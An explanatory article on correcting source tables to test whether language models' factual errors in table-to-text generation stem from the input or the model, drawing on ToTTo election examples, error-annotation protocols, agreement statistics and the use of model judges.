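# Correcting source tables to test whether a language model's factual errors come from the model or from its input

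## What the correction test is and why the cause of an error is hard to find

Table-to-text generation is the task of producing sentences that describe the contents of a table. Language models do this fluently but sometimes get the facts wrong. In a correction test, researchers look for the cause by correcting the model's input, running the same model again and comparing the two texts. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, give an example from the 1996 election for Washington, D.C.'s delegate to the US House of Representatives. Eleanor Holmes Norton, the Democratic incumbent, won 90.00% of the vote, and Sprague Simonds, the Republican, took 7.54%. The researchers gave Llama 2 both names and Simonds's party and vote share, but left out Norton's party and vote share. The model wrote that Norton had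 won with 7.54% and that Simonds had received 22.38%, a figure that no candidate in that election obtained. When the researchers added the two missing cells, the model wrote that Norton, the Democratic candidate, had won with 90% and that Simonds had received 7.54%.

The Wikipedia table behind this example was correct, and only the portion of it that reached the model changed between the two runs. Yet a careful writer given the same incomplete input would have left out Norton's share, and nothing in that input supported the figure of 22.38%. Poor input and the model's tendency to fill gaps both contributed to the false sentences. Knowing how much each contributed helps in deciding whether to improve the data or the model.

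### From a table to a string of cells

The Norton table comes from ToTTo, a dataset of more than 120,000 training examples that researchers at Google built from Wikipedia. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as writing one sentence that describes a set of highlighted cells in a table, given the table and its page and section titles.

The team first used automatic rules to pair tables with Wikipedia sentences that seemed to be about them, for instance when a sentence matched at least three cells in one row. Annotators then highlighted the cells that supported the sentence, deleted whatever the table did not support, and replaced pronouns with names. For example, they edited a sentence about the Uruguayan footballer Cristhian Stuani to remove the mention of the teammate whose cross he had finished, because the table of his international goals did not include that detail.

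The annotators chose cells with a finished sentence in front of them, while the model gets the cells and must write the sentence, which Parikh and colleagues acknowledge is harder. Cells that are enough to check a sentence may be too few to write one. The selection also depends partly on chance. Three annotators worked on each example in the development set, from which the Aberdeen team took its election tables. All three picked exactly the same cells 73.74% of the time, and the dataset includes only one of the three selections, chosen at random.

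Selecting cells from a table can leave out context that a model needs. Passing the whole table would avoid this, but it makes it harder for the model to identify what the sentence should be about. The median ToTTo table has 87 cells, of which annotators highlighted a median of three. When Parikh and colleagues gave a model only the highlighted cells with their headers and the titles, its sentences scored 43.9 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written reference sentences. With the full table, the score fell to 26.8.

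A language model also reads a sequence and not a grid, so a program has to flatten the selected cells into one line of text. In ToTTo's format a pair of tags encloses each cell, and inside it a second pair encloses the column header. The Norton input opens with the page title, "1996 United States House of Representatives election", which does not mention Washington. Four cells follow:

| Position in the string | Cell value | Column header |
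|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eleanor Holmes Norton (inc.) | Candidate |
| 2 | Republican | Party |
| 3 | Sprague Simonds | Candidate |
| 4 | 7.54 | % |

This string has no tag to show where one row of the table ends and the next begins. It contains two candidates, one party and one percentage, and only the order of the cells suggests which candidate the party and the percentage belong to. Llama 2 matched the party with the right candidate but the percentage with the wrong one.

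### Where a fault can enter

An error may come from the source table, which can be wrong, or correct but hard to read. In a Wikipedia table on the 2014 Senate elections, for example, a single cell holds the names, parties and vote shares of four Alaskan candidates. Ehud Reiter, one of the Aberdeen researchers, had suspected the input for years, and in *Bad Data Means Bad Output* (2019) he called low-quality input data perhaps the most common reason for bad generated text. That was his judgement as a practitioner, and the correction test is a way to check it case by case.

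A correct table can still lose information before it reaches the model. In the Norton example, the selection stage dropped two cells, and flattening then removed the row boundaries that might have limited the damage. Layout also affects how many errors a model makes. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) gave two newer models the play-by-play records of the same basketball games in three layouts and counted very different numbers of errors.

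Training data can cause errors, and inspecting the table does not reveal this cause. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes training pairs in which the text contains information that its source lacks. A model trained on many such pairs can learn to add unsupported details. *ToTTo* (Parikh and Wang, 2021) cites a model that had to summarise the Wikipedia fact box of the Belgian footballer Constant Vanden Stock and described him as an American figure skater. The example comes from Wikibio, a dataset that pairs tables with sentences they only partly support, so it is hard to tell whether the noisy pairs or the model caused the error.

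ToTTo's deletion step was meant to eliminate noisy table-sentence pairs, but errors persisted. Human judges found 76.2% of the sentences from one of the two best early models faithful to the table or to a reference sentence, compared with 93.6% of the sentences annotators produced. Parikh and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models struggle with faithfulness even when their reference sentences are clean. The inference is reasonable, but the cleaning covered only the table-sentence pairs, not the much larger body of text the model had trained on beforehand.

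The remaining possible cause is the model's own handling of the input. The model may misread the table, attaching a value to the wrong name, or it may read the table correctly and still write a likely-sounding phrase that the cells do not support. Attributing an error to the model is still a broad diagnosis. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) sorts the causes of such errors into six stages of development: data collection, architecture, pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluation, and inference (when the finished model generates text).

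### What the word "hallucination" leaves open

Researchers call many of these errors hallucinations. Ji and colleagues say the standard definition is generated content "that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". For a table, this means content that the table contradicts or does not support, although some researchers use the word only for unsupported content.

An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Ji and colleagues give the example of a basketball table in which the Houston Rockets have 18 wins and 5 losses. A summary that gives their record as 18-4 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that Houston has won two straight games contains an extrinsic one, because the table has no information about earlier games.

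An extrinsic hallucination may be true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article did not mention the year, but more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong.

The Norton sentences are hard to classify in these terms. Both figures contradict the full table, where Norton's row has 90.00 and Simonds's has 7.54. The contradiction with the four cells that the model received is much less clear, because the string never states whose percentage 7.54 is, and 22.38 is unsupported. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that confusion of this kind is common and that anyone who uses the word "hallucination" should specify what counts as true,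 what input was available to the model, and which source prevails in a conflict. The Aberdeen annotators, unlike the model, had the complete table, and their guidelines told them to consult the unhighlighted cells in the same row. They marked both figures as number errors, a category they count as intrinsic. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the correction then expanded the input available to the model without changing what counted as true.

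Even an agreed label does not identify the cause of an error. Maynez and colleagues suggested that a model that represents its input poorly will be vulnerable to intrinsic errors, and that one whose text-producing part draws too little on the source will be prone to extrinsic ones. This is plausible, but it remains a conjecture about the model's internal workings, based on its output. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) object in *From Architecture to Output* that the labels describe how an output relates to a reference and carry no information about the computation that produced it, "and so nothing about where to intervene". The Norton example supports their objection. A percentage attached to the wrong person looks like misreading, and a percentage not found in the source looks like invention, but supplying the same two cells removed both errors.

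The false sentence about Norton is consistent with four explanations. Llama 2 might have given her 7.54% because her own share was missing, because the flattened string had no row boundaries, or because in its training data the first percentage in an election report usually belonged to the winner. It might also have made the same mistake with a perfect table. Comparing the sentence with the input narrows the possibilities a little by revealing that two cells were missing, but it doesn't show that the missing cells caused the error, since many models write correct sentences from defective tables. Telling the explanations apart requires changing the input and checking what the model then writes.

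### The test in four steps

The procedure that Sundararajan and colleagues followed comes down to this:

1. Find an error. A person compares the generated text with the table and marks each word or phrase that is wrong.
2. Identify a suspected input problem, such as a missing cell, an unclear header or several values packed into one cell.
3. Correct that problem in the input.
4. Run the same model on the corrected input, mark the errors in the new text in the same way, and compare.

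In the text generated from the Norton table, two percentages are wrong. The suspected cause is that the table lacks her party and vote share, so the correction adds those two cells. The text generated from the corrected table contains neither error. In other cases, the error remains after the correction, a new error replaces it, or the model leaves out the disputed content. Leaving it out lowers the error count but doesn't give the reader the missing fact.

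Only the input should differ between the two runs, because any other change could also explain a difference in the output. Many systems choose each word partly by chance and can produce different texts from the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues set Llama 2's temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, so a change in its text is unlikely to be due to chance. But they tailored its prompt to each table. For corrected tables, they commonly used a prompt telling the model to determine the winner from the highest number of votes, whereas in one prompt for the original tables they asked only for a one-sentence summary that kept to the table. Where the prompt changed along with the table, some of the improvement may be due to the prompt. Their experiments with T5, an older Google model, don't have this problem because T5 received no instructions.

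The researchers tested T5 and Llama 2, both long superseded. They trained two versions of T5 on ToTTo. They used Llama 2 without such training, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), compressed enough to run on a Mac's ordinary processor. They warn that their results may not generalise to other models, and their error rates are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The design of the experiments is still useful. Reiter (2024), in *Well structured input data helps LLMs*, argues that advice about models and prompts can go out of date within a month, while the principles of database normalisation, the standard rules for organising data into tables, have hardly changed in decades. He expects well-structured input to keep helping newer models. Researchers can test this on each new model with the same original and corrected tables.

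## How factual errors in generated text are marked and counted

The correction test compares two error counts, so its result depends on what the annotators count as an error. The Aberdeen studies use a protocol that Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter introduced in 2020 for computer-written summaries of basketball games. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) describes it in full. An annotator reads the text alongside the game's statistics, highlights each incorrect word or phrase and assigns it a category. Three people mark each summary, and a curator keeps the errors that at least two of them found. Marking a 300-word text this way costs about $30.

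### The error categories

Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2022), in *Error Analysis of ToTTo Table-to-Text Neural NLG Models*, applied an early version of the scheme to 5,278 sentences about politics. For the 2024 correction experiments, Sundararajan and colleagues dropped a category for statements that annotators could not check and introduced one for additions. That left eight categories, shown here with examples from their guidelines:

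| Category | Generated text | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Urban Ahlin" is Deputy Speaker of the Riksdag | The table has Tobias Billström |
| Number | Turnout was "8,90%" | It was 81.90% |
| Date | Cletus Avoka was a minister until "2012" | His term ended in 2010 |
| Word | Ling "won" against Josh Newman | Ling lost |
| Context | An election "for mayor of Florence Pendleton" | Florence Pendleton is a person, not a place |
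| Addition | An Algerian election took place on "May 17" | The input gives no day or month |
| Other | "GSSSDULSVDHSS" gained 5.31% of the vote | The party name is gibberish |
| Non-English | "Pawe Gra" | The name is Paweł Graś |

An addition, like an extrinsic hallucination, may be true. Llama 2 correctly wrote that the 2014 US Senate elections took place on November 4, but the annotator marked the date because the input did not contain it.

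The context category is harder to apply. Thomson and Reiter meant it for statements that are literally true but misleading. For example, in a passage about the Memphis Grizzlies, one system wrote that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points, which he did score, but for the other team. Under the ToTTo guidelines, the category also covers passages too muddled to mark word by word and unsupported assumptions, which are similar to additions.

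Annotators who agree that a sentence is wrong may still count its errors differently. Thomson and colleagues discuss the sentence "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had six rebounds", where the figures are Solomon Hill's. An annotator can mark one wrong name or two wrong numbers. Under the protocol, annotators should choose the smaller count, but it can be difficult to find. One annotator marked seven errors in a garbled sentence and another marked nine, because they disagreed about which player it described.

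### Why omissions are counted apart

Annotators can highlight a wrong word but not a missing fact, so *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining highlighting with another method where omissions matter. Omissions are also unavoidable in long texts, since a 300-word summary cannot convey a thousand data points. Thomson and colleagues treat the choice of what to include separately from accuracy.

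A ToTTo description is a single sentence about a few cells, so an omission there is more likely to be a fault. Sundararajan and colleagues recorded omissions but kept them out of the error totals. In a pilot study of 754 sentences from T5-base, the smaller of their two T5 models, 17% contained a factual error, 36% contained an omission but no factual error, and 47% contained neither. The 36% excludes sentences with both an omission and a factual error, which were counted in the first group.

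A model that says less after a correction would seem more accurate unless omissions were recorded separately. To check for this, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, had two language models rate from 1 to 5 how much of the important input each text covered. Their small models trained on synthetic examples made fewer errors than models of the same size without that training and also covered more of the input, so the drop in errors did not come from leaving things out.

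### Three ways to count

Researchers can report the total number of errors, the number per 100 words, or the share of texts with no error. The second is the total divided by the number of words, times 100. Suppose a model describes the same four tables three times, from three versions of the input:

| Input | Errors in each text | Total words | Total errors | Errors per 100 words | Texts with no error |
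|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 200 | 4 | 2.0 | 0 of 4 |
| B | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 600 | 6 | 1.0 | 0 of 4 |
| C | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 320 | 8 | 2.5 | 3 of 4 |

Version A has the fewest errors, version B has the lowest error rate, and version C has the most error-free texts. A publisher who discards any text with a mistake would choose C. Counting total errors favours short texts, and a model can lower its error rate by adding easy, correct sentences.

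In the basketball study, total errors and errors per 100 words rank the two models differently. Across all its summaries, Llama 3.1 made 1,575 errors and Qwen2.5 made 1,737. But Llama wrote less, so its rate was higher, at 4.29 errors per 100 words against Qwen's 3.82. These figures include opinions such as "flashes of brilliance", which Sundararajan and colleagues marked but do not class as factual errors. Without the opinions, the rates would be 3.98 for Llama and 3.21 for Qwen.

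The share of error-free texts depends on whether omissions count as errors. In the T5-base pilot, it is 47% if they do and 84% if only factual errors count. All three measures weight every error equally, so naming the wrong winner of an election counts the same as misspelling a name.

### How far annotators agree

In the ToTTo study, one of the researchers marked nearly all the texts. To check the marking, three annotators each worked through the same 60 texts, and Sundararajan and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance:

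κ = (Pₐ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₐ is the observed agreement, the share of annotator pairs that chose the same category, averaged over the items. Pₑ is the agreement expected if annotators assigned categories at random but used each one as often as they really did. It equals the sum of the squares of each category's share of all the labels. If pairs agree 70% of the time and chance would produce 20%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.625. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

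The annotators' agreement score was 0.622, which the researchers describe as substantial. They usually highlighted the same words but sometimes put them in different categories, most often confusing context, addition and word errors. Of the 26 context entries in the published comparison, only 7 were unanimous, while 9 involved confusion with word errors and 6 with additions. A fall in total errors after a correction is therefore firmer evidence than a fall in context errors alone.

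Kappa also requires a fixed list of items to label. Annotators who highlight freely may mark different numbers of phrases, so Kasner and colleagues reject the two-person version of kappa for such work. The basketball study measured agreement by simple overlap instead. A second annotator marked 9 of the 180 summaries. Together, the two annotators found 188 errors and agreed on 151 (80.3%). Agreement was 96.4% on numbers, 56.5% on objective wording, such as a jump shot described as a layup, and about 31% on opinions.

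The overall agreement figure is probably too high for the full dataset, because numbers made up 60% of the errors in the nine summaries but only about a third of those in all 180. Weighting the agreement in each category by its share of errors in the full dataset gives roughly 70%. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports a similar gap between figures and wording in financial text, with a kappa of 0.883 for invented currency amounts and 0.451 for implicit claims.

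Annotators also miss errors. When Thomson and colleagues compared three annotators with a verified list of errors, each had found 82% to 87% of them, and any two together had found more than 95%. Since one person marked most of the texts in both Aberdeen studies, the published totals are probably too low. The percentage reduction is still accurate if the annotator misses the same share of errors before and after the source tables are corrected, which is more likely if the annotator doesn't know which input produced each text.

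### Which table the text is checked against

Correcting a table can change the standard by which annotators judge a text. The original Norton input did not include her party. If a model given that input wrote "Norton, a Democrat, won", an annotator who checked the sentence against the input alone would mark "a Democrat" as an addition. If the researchers then added the missing cell and the model wrote the same sentence, the annotator would no longer mark that error.

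Adding cells to the input can reduce the number of unsupported statements in a given sentence but cannot increase it, because the larger input still supports everything the smaller one did. Any such reduction makes the correction look better. Removing cells has the opposite effect. When Sundararajan and colleagues split up the crowded Alaska cell, they kept only the two leading candidates, so a sentence giving Mark Fish's 3.7% would have had support in the original input but not in the corrected one.

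*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) separates two standards that researchers often mix. Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if any of its claims lacks support in the reference. Under factual correctness, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and untrue. A true detail that is missing from the reference fails the first standard but passes the second, so adding that detail to the source table changes only the faithfulness result.

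Under Thomson and Reiter's protocol, a statement is an error if it is false in the real world. If a model infers that the Grizzlies played a home game in Memphis, and they did, the statement is not an error even though the data omits the location. This standard stays fixed during a correction test, but it also counts mistakes that the model faithfully repeats from the source table as errors.

The ToTTo guidelines fall between the two. Annotators may consult the whole row, so the standard for marking errors stays the same when a correction only gives the model another cell from that row, as in the Norton example. The standard is less consistent when researchers add wording that the table lacked, such as the full form of an abbreviated party name. The basketball study largely avoids this problem because annotators check every summary against the same game records, whatever layout the model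 received.

A writer must therefore say which table each text was checked against. Checking the original texts against both the original and the corrected table also shows how much the error count changes because of the table alone. Suppose the original texts contain 10 errors when checked against the original table and 7 when checked against the corrected one, and the new texts contain 3 errors when checked against the corrected table. Of the seven-error drop from 10 to 3, three errors are due to the change of table and four to a change in what the model wrote.

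### Whether language models can do the marking

Annotating one basketball summary took 30 to 60 minutes, and one eligible annotator withdrew because of the time required. In a 2021 competition for automatic checkers run by Thomson and Reiter, the best fully automatic entry found 69% of the known errors, and 76% of the errors it reported were real. It found no context errors.

Language models have made automatic marking much more flexible. Kasner and colleagues asked six of them to highlight errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports generated from data. The strongest mostly matched the level of agreement between two human annotators, but that level was low. The researchers also reviewed samples of the marks. They judged about half of the models' marks to be fully correct, across this task and a second one on propaganda, and 45% of paid crowdworkers' marks on the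 data-based texts. Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini, one of the stronger models. These results make a model a plausible substitute for crowdworkers, but they are weaker evidence that it could replace a trained annotator who knows the subject.

Results are better for ranking systems. Song and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's error counts with those of three human annotators, and the correlation across four systems ranged from 0.73 to 0.94, depending on the type of data. These figures are imprecise because there were only four systems and 12 texts of each type per system. For statements the annotators considered misleading, the correlation was negative in two of the five types of data. The annotators agreed with each other far more about systems (Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.902) than about individual texts (0.578). In *FreshTab*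 (2025), which deals specifically with tables, the correlation between an older model, Llama 3.3, and human annotators was 0.53.

Researchers running a correction test often need more than a ranking, because they want to know whether a particular error disappeared. Models detect errors more reliably than they classify them. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of AI agents doing industrial tasks, a model judge detected 92.2% of the faulty runs that humans had identified, but its labels for the type or location of the fault differed from theirs in 32 cases. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically for detection. It distinguished faulty from correct texts 89.1% of the time and identified the exact type of fault 83.1% of the time, but another model had inserted the faults deliberately, which may make them easier to detect than natural errors.

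A model judge, like a human annotator, can miscount errors if its instructions don't state the standard to apply. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven model judges on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. Two humans agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.808) more than any of the judges agreed with the human annotator. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement with the annotator improved when the prompt asked whether the answer was factually correct instead of whether the reference supported it.

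Tables add a further risk because the judge must read the same data as the model it is checking. Kasner and colleagues found judges claiming that wind-speed measurements were missing when they were there. If an unclear header misleads both the writer and the judge, the judge will overlook the error, and the count before correction will be too low. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) gave its judge the correct answer to each question so that it would check the table more carefully. In a correction test, the equivalent precaution is to give the judge the corrected table when it checks the texts generated before and after correction.

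Human labels are imperfect too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people re-examined cases where language models disagreed with the original labels, and the models' measured accuracy rose. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), one model agreed with humans more closely than the humans agreed with each other about which passages were error-free.

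For now, the safest method is for a model to propose errors and a person to confirm them. In the best entry in the 2021 competition, software highlighted suspicious phrases and a human annotator decided what to mark. This method found 84% of the errors, and 88% of the marks were correct. Stronger models should find more of the errors in the first pass, but researchers still need to test that pass against a sample marked by experts, using texts from both the original and the corrected input.

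## How a faulty source table is diagnosed and corrected

After annotators mark the errors in a text, researchers look for faults in the input that could have caused them. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for the 210 sentences in which their T5 models had made factual errors, 124 from T5-base and 86 from T5-large. They compared the Wikipedia tables with the cells that had reached the model and sorted the problems into six types. Because they concentrated on sentences with errors, these types describe what may have gone wrong in those cases, but not how often a crowded cell or a missing label leads to a mistake.

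### Six types of input problem

A non-atomic cell holds several values where it should hold one. Database designers rule out such cells under a principle called first normal form. In their 2022 error analysis, Sundararajan and colleagues discussed a table on Noor Hassanali, president of Trinidad and Tobago from 1987 to 1997. One cell listed the two years in which he won election, "1987, 1992", and a model treated them as the start and end of his presidency. The 2024 study distinguishes cells that combine several details about one person from cells that combine details about several people.

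The input in the Norton example is missing cells because of how Parikh and colleagues at Google built ToTTo. They told annotators that row and column headers did not need highlighting. When a table's first column labels its rows, an annotator following this instruction could easily leave the labels out. In 2022 the Aberdeen researchers set aside 37 to 46 of each model's 754 sentences because the input lacked the right cells or included irrelevant ones. In 2024 they treated missing cells as a fault to repair.

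Some tables give results as sentences. In a table on the 1914 US Senate elections, the South Dakota entry reads "Incumbent lost renomination. New senator elected. Democratic gain." A reader who knows American politics will understand that Senator Coe Crawford lost his party's nomination and that a Democrat then won the seat. The cell does not name the person who beat Crawford for the nomination, and the model has to infer how these sentences relate to the candidates in the next column.

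Very long tables also cause trouble, especially when they have nested headers. One ToTTo table lists the 435 members of the US House of Representatives by seniority. Sub-headings such as "Fifteen consecutive terms" divide its rows, so the meaning of a row can depend on a sub-heading far above it.

The researchers class the other two problems as specific to politics. The first is the use of symbols as headers, to which they attribute 5% of errors. In a table on the 2012 by-election in Cardiff South and Penarth, a column headed "±" gives the change in each party's vote share since the previous election. The Liberal Democrats had 10.8% of the vote and a change of −11.5, but T5-large wrote that they had won 11.5%. The second problem is abbreviated party names, which cause similar confusion.

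The other political problem is a list of candidates where the page title names a loser. Ling Ling Chang lost a 2016 race for the California State Senate to Josh Newman, by 49.6% to 50.4%. The table comes from her Wikipedia page, which has her name as its title, and both T5 models wrote that she had defeated Newman. The researchers observed that models tend to favour whichever candidate appears first in the input. But the original input lacked one candidate's party and vote share, so this table also has the missing-cell problem. Because the types overlap, a single wrong verb may have more than one possible cause in the input.

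### The correction procedure

The researchers set out their method as pseudocode, an outline of a computer program in near-English. A main function takes a table and its title and goes through six steps in a fixed order:

| Step | What a person has to judge | Effect on the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the size | How to shorten a table with more than 20 rows or 10 columns | None |
| 2. Record the order of names | Which names are candidates, and whether one is in the title | None |
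| 3. Split non-atomic cells | Which cells hold several values, and where to divide them | One value per cell, in new columns |
| 4. Repair headers | Which headers are wrong or unclear | New header text |
| 5. Fill missing values | Which cells a row needs | More cells reach the model |
| 6. Replace symbols and abbreviations | What each one stands for | Words in place of symbols |

The first two steps only diagnose problems. If a table is too large, the function stops with a request for fewer records, and a person must shorten the table before the other steps can begin. For the list of House members, the researchers moved the sub-headings into a separate column and then kept 20 records, ranked 1 to 10 and 426 to 435. They chose the 20-row limit from experience with their models. The larger models could handle simple tables below that size, while T5-base and the smaller Llama 2 struggled even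 at 20 rows. At least half of ToTTo tables fall within the limit, since the median table has 16 rows, although a minority of very long tables raises the average to 32.7.

The second step checks whether a candidate's name appears in the title, only in the rows, or in neither. The function returns the names in order, but no later step uses them. The researchers added missing parties, names and vote counts but did not change the title or the order of the names. The first name in the input therefore stays the same after correction. Testing directly whether a model favours the first name would require changing only the order of the names.

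Steps 3 to 6 change the table. Splitting cells before repairing headers makes sense because every new column needs a header. The pseudocode is best read as a checklist, since functions such as CellIsNonAtomic and HeaderIsIncorrect stand for decisions that a person makes by looking at the table. One function is named abbreviatePartyNames, although the researchers describe writing abbreviated names out in full.

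Because correcting a table relies on judgement, two careful people might correct the same one differently. The published agreement score of 0.622 applies to marking errors, not correcting tables. The researchers also chose the tables because of errors they had already seen. Someone who knows that a model has named the wrong winner can supply the cell that rules the mistake out. An organisation cleaning its data in advance, without that knowledge, might repair less or repair the wrong things. A stricter test would be to write the correction rules first and apply them to tables whose outputs nobody had yet read.

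To support putting tables into a standard form, the Aberdeen researchers cite Chang and Fosler-Lussier's *How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL* (2023), a study of models that translate questions into database queries. With OpenAI's Codex, "normalized" database descriptions improved the results in every prompt format the study tried. This supports the practice only loosely, because those descriptions used fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than the originals. Splitting a crowded table cell usually makes the input longer, since each new cell needs its own tags and header.

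### A crowded table: the 2014 Senate elections

The table on the 2014 US Senate elections has one row per state and puts all of a state's candidates in one cell. The Alaska cell holds four names, four parties and four percentages. After flattening, these twelve values stand between one pair of cell tags, under the single header "Candidates". The Virginia cell holds nine values in the same way. The researchers gave each candidate a row and put the state, name, party and percentage in separate columns. They kept only the two leading candidates in each state:

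| State | Candidate | Party | Share of vote | In the corrected table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Dan Sullivan | Republican | 48.0% | Yes |
| Alaska | Mark Begich | Democratic | 45.8% | Yes |
| Alaska | Mark Fish | Libertarian | 3.7% | No |
| Alaska | Ted Gianoutsos | Independent | 2.0% | No |
| Virginia | Mark Warner | Democratic | 49.1% | Yes |
| Virginia | Ed Gillespie | Republican | 48.3% | Yes |
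| Virginia | Robert Sarvis | Libertarian | 2.4% | No |

Given the original input, T5-base generated "Dan Sullivan (R) defeated Mark Begich (D) 45.8% to 3.7%". The winner and loser were correct, but 45.8% was Begich's share and 3.7% was Fish's. For Virginia, its output had Warner winning by 49.1% to 2.4%, which skipped Gillespie and used the third-placed candidate's share. The smaller Llama 2 model's output left out both states and described the national balance of power in Congress, which was not in the input.

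With the corrected input, T5-base correctly generated that Sullivan had won Alaska with 48.0% and Warner had won Virginia with 49.1%, but it left out the losing candidates. Llama 2's output included all four candidates with their correct shares. T5-base provides the cleaner comparison because it received no prompt.

The correction does not establish that T5-base failed because it could not separate the values in a crowded cell. It split the cells, but it also deleted three candidates. The figures that T5-base wrongly gave as the losing shares, 3.7% and 2.4%, both belonged to deleted candidates, so the model could not have copied them from the corrected table however the cells were arranged. Testing two more versions of the table would help separate the explanations. One would keep all seven candidates in separate rows, and the other would leave the cells crowded but list only the two leading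 candidates in each. If the errors disappeared with the first version and remained with the second, the layout would be the more likely cause.

### Missing labels: Minnesota Amendment 2

In November 2012, Minnesota voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have required them to show photo identification at the polls. The ToTTo table on the result has two rows, one labeled "Referendum failed No" with 1,588,752 votes (53.84%) and one labeled "Yes" with 1,362,030 votes (46.16%).

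The original input contained neither label, so the models received the title of the measure and figures for two unnamed options. A person given the same input could not have told whether the measure had passed. T5-base and the smaller Llama 2 model both reported the larger figure as the vote in favour. T5-base wrote that 53.84% of voters had approved the amendment, and it gave the other option's figure, 46.16%, as the turnout. Llama 2 wrote that "53.84% of Minnesota voters voted for Management 2", which also gets the name of the measure wrong.

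The correction added the two labels to the models' input and left the rest of the table unchanged. T5-base then wrote that 53.84% had defeated the amendment while 46.16% had voted in favour, and Llama 2 wrote that 53.84% had voted no and 46.16% yes. The researchers use yellow highlighting to mark the cells they passed to a model. The two versions of this table look identical in a plain-text copy of the paper, so anyone repeating the experiment should work from the published PDF.

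The label "Referendum failed No" is itself non-atomic because it contains both the option voters chose and the outcome of the vote. The corrected input therefore supplied the missing label and also stated that the measure had failed. T5-base may have inferred from the two percentages that No had won, or it may have paraphrased "failed" as "defeated". Passing only "No" would show whether the model could infer the outcome from the figures.

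The "No" label is also slightly inaccurate, and the correction did not fix it. According to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *2012 Constitutional Amendment 2 Estimated Yes Votes by County* (2012), an amendment's passage depends on the total number of people who vote in the election. Skipping the question therefore counts against the amendment, and the Star Tribune's *Voter ID drive rejected* combined No votes with skipped ballots in reporting the result. Ballotpedia's *Minnesota Amendment 2, Require Photo Voter Identification Measure (2012)* gives 1,539,044 No votes, 49,708 fewer than the ToTTo table. The table's "No" row thus appears to include blank ballots, and about 52.2% of voters marked No.

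Correcting the input made Llama 2's sentence match the table, but the sentence puts the No vote more than a percentage point too high because the table's figure is wrong. The Aberdeen researchers counted the sentence as free of errors, which is reasonable for a study of whether models follow their tables. An annotator checking it against the real election would have grounds to mark the figure as an error.

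### Four kinds of correction

The researchers group their corrections by the fault that each one repairs. Their examples can also be sorted by what happens to the information in the input. The paper does not make this distinction, but it matters for the test, because each kind of correction tests a different hypothesis about the error:

| Kind | What happens to the information | Example | Hypothesis |
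|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange | The facts stay the same and change position | Each Senate candidate gets a row | The model could not tell which values belonged together |
| Add | The model receives facts it lacked | The input includes Norton's vote share | The model filled a gap with a guess |
| Clarify | The values stay the same and the labels become plainer | "±" becomes "± % difference with previous election" | The model had the value but mistook its meaning |
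| Remove | The model receives fewer facts | A list of 435 House members shrinks to 20 | The model had too much material, or used the wrong part of it |

Rearranging a table best isolates how a model handles it, because both versions contain everything the model needs. A more capable model could in principle write a correct sentence from the original. But no model, however capable, could have reported Norton's 90% from an input that left it out. Adding a missing cell therefore tests whether the gap led the model to guess, which depends on its caution as much as its reading.

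An added cell must also be relevant to the error. One ToTTo table concerns the lifespans of Japanese prime ministers, including Sanetomi Sanjō, who had the shortest life of them and died aged 53. Both T5 models called him the longest-lived, while both Llama 2 models gave his lifespan as his time in office, writing that he had served for 53 years. The researchers added a cell giving his actual time in office, 60 days. This contradicted the Llama 2 models' error, and with an adjusted prompt they stopped making it. But his time in office doesn't show whether he lived longer than other prime ministers, and the T5 models repeated their mistake. A fairer test for T5 would have been to add his rank or the other prime ministers' lifespans.

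Clarifying a table falls between rearranging its contents and adding to them, because whether a new header adds information depends on the reader. A British political journalist would already understand "±" in an election table, but a model that has never learned the convention needs the new header to supply that fact. The new label must also be correct. The researchers give the new Cardiff header as "± seats compared to the previous election" in one place and as a percentage difference in another. Only the percentage makes sense, since a by-election fills a single seat.

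Removing material from the input can lower a model's error total even if the model handles each fact no better, because it has fewer facts to get wrong. Comparing the statements that both versions of the input support is more informative. In the Senate example, that means checking what the model wrote about Sullivan, Begich, Warner and Gillespie before and after the correction.

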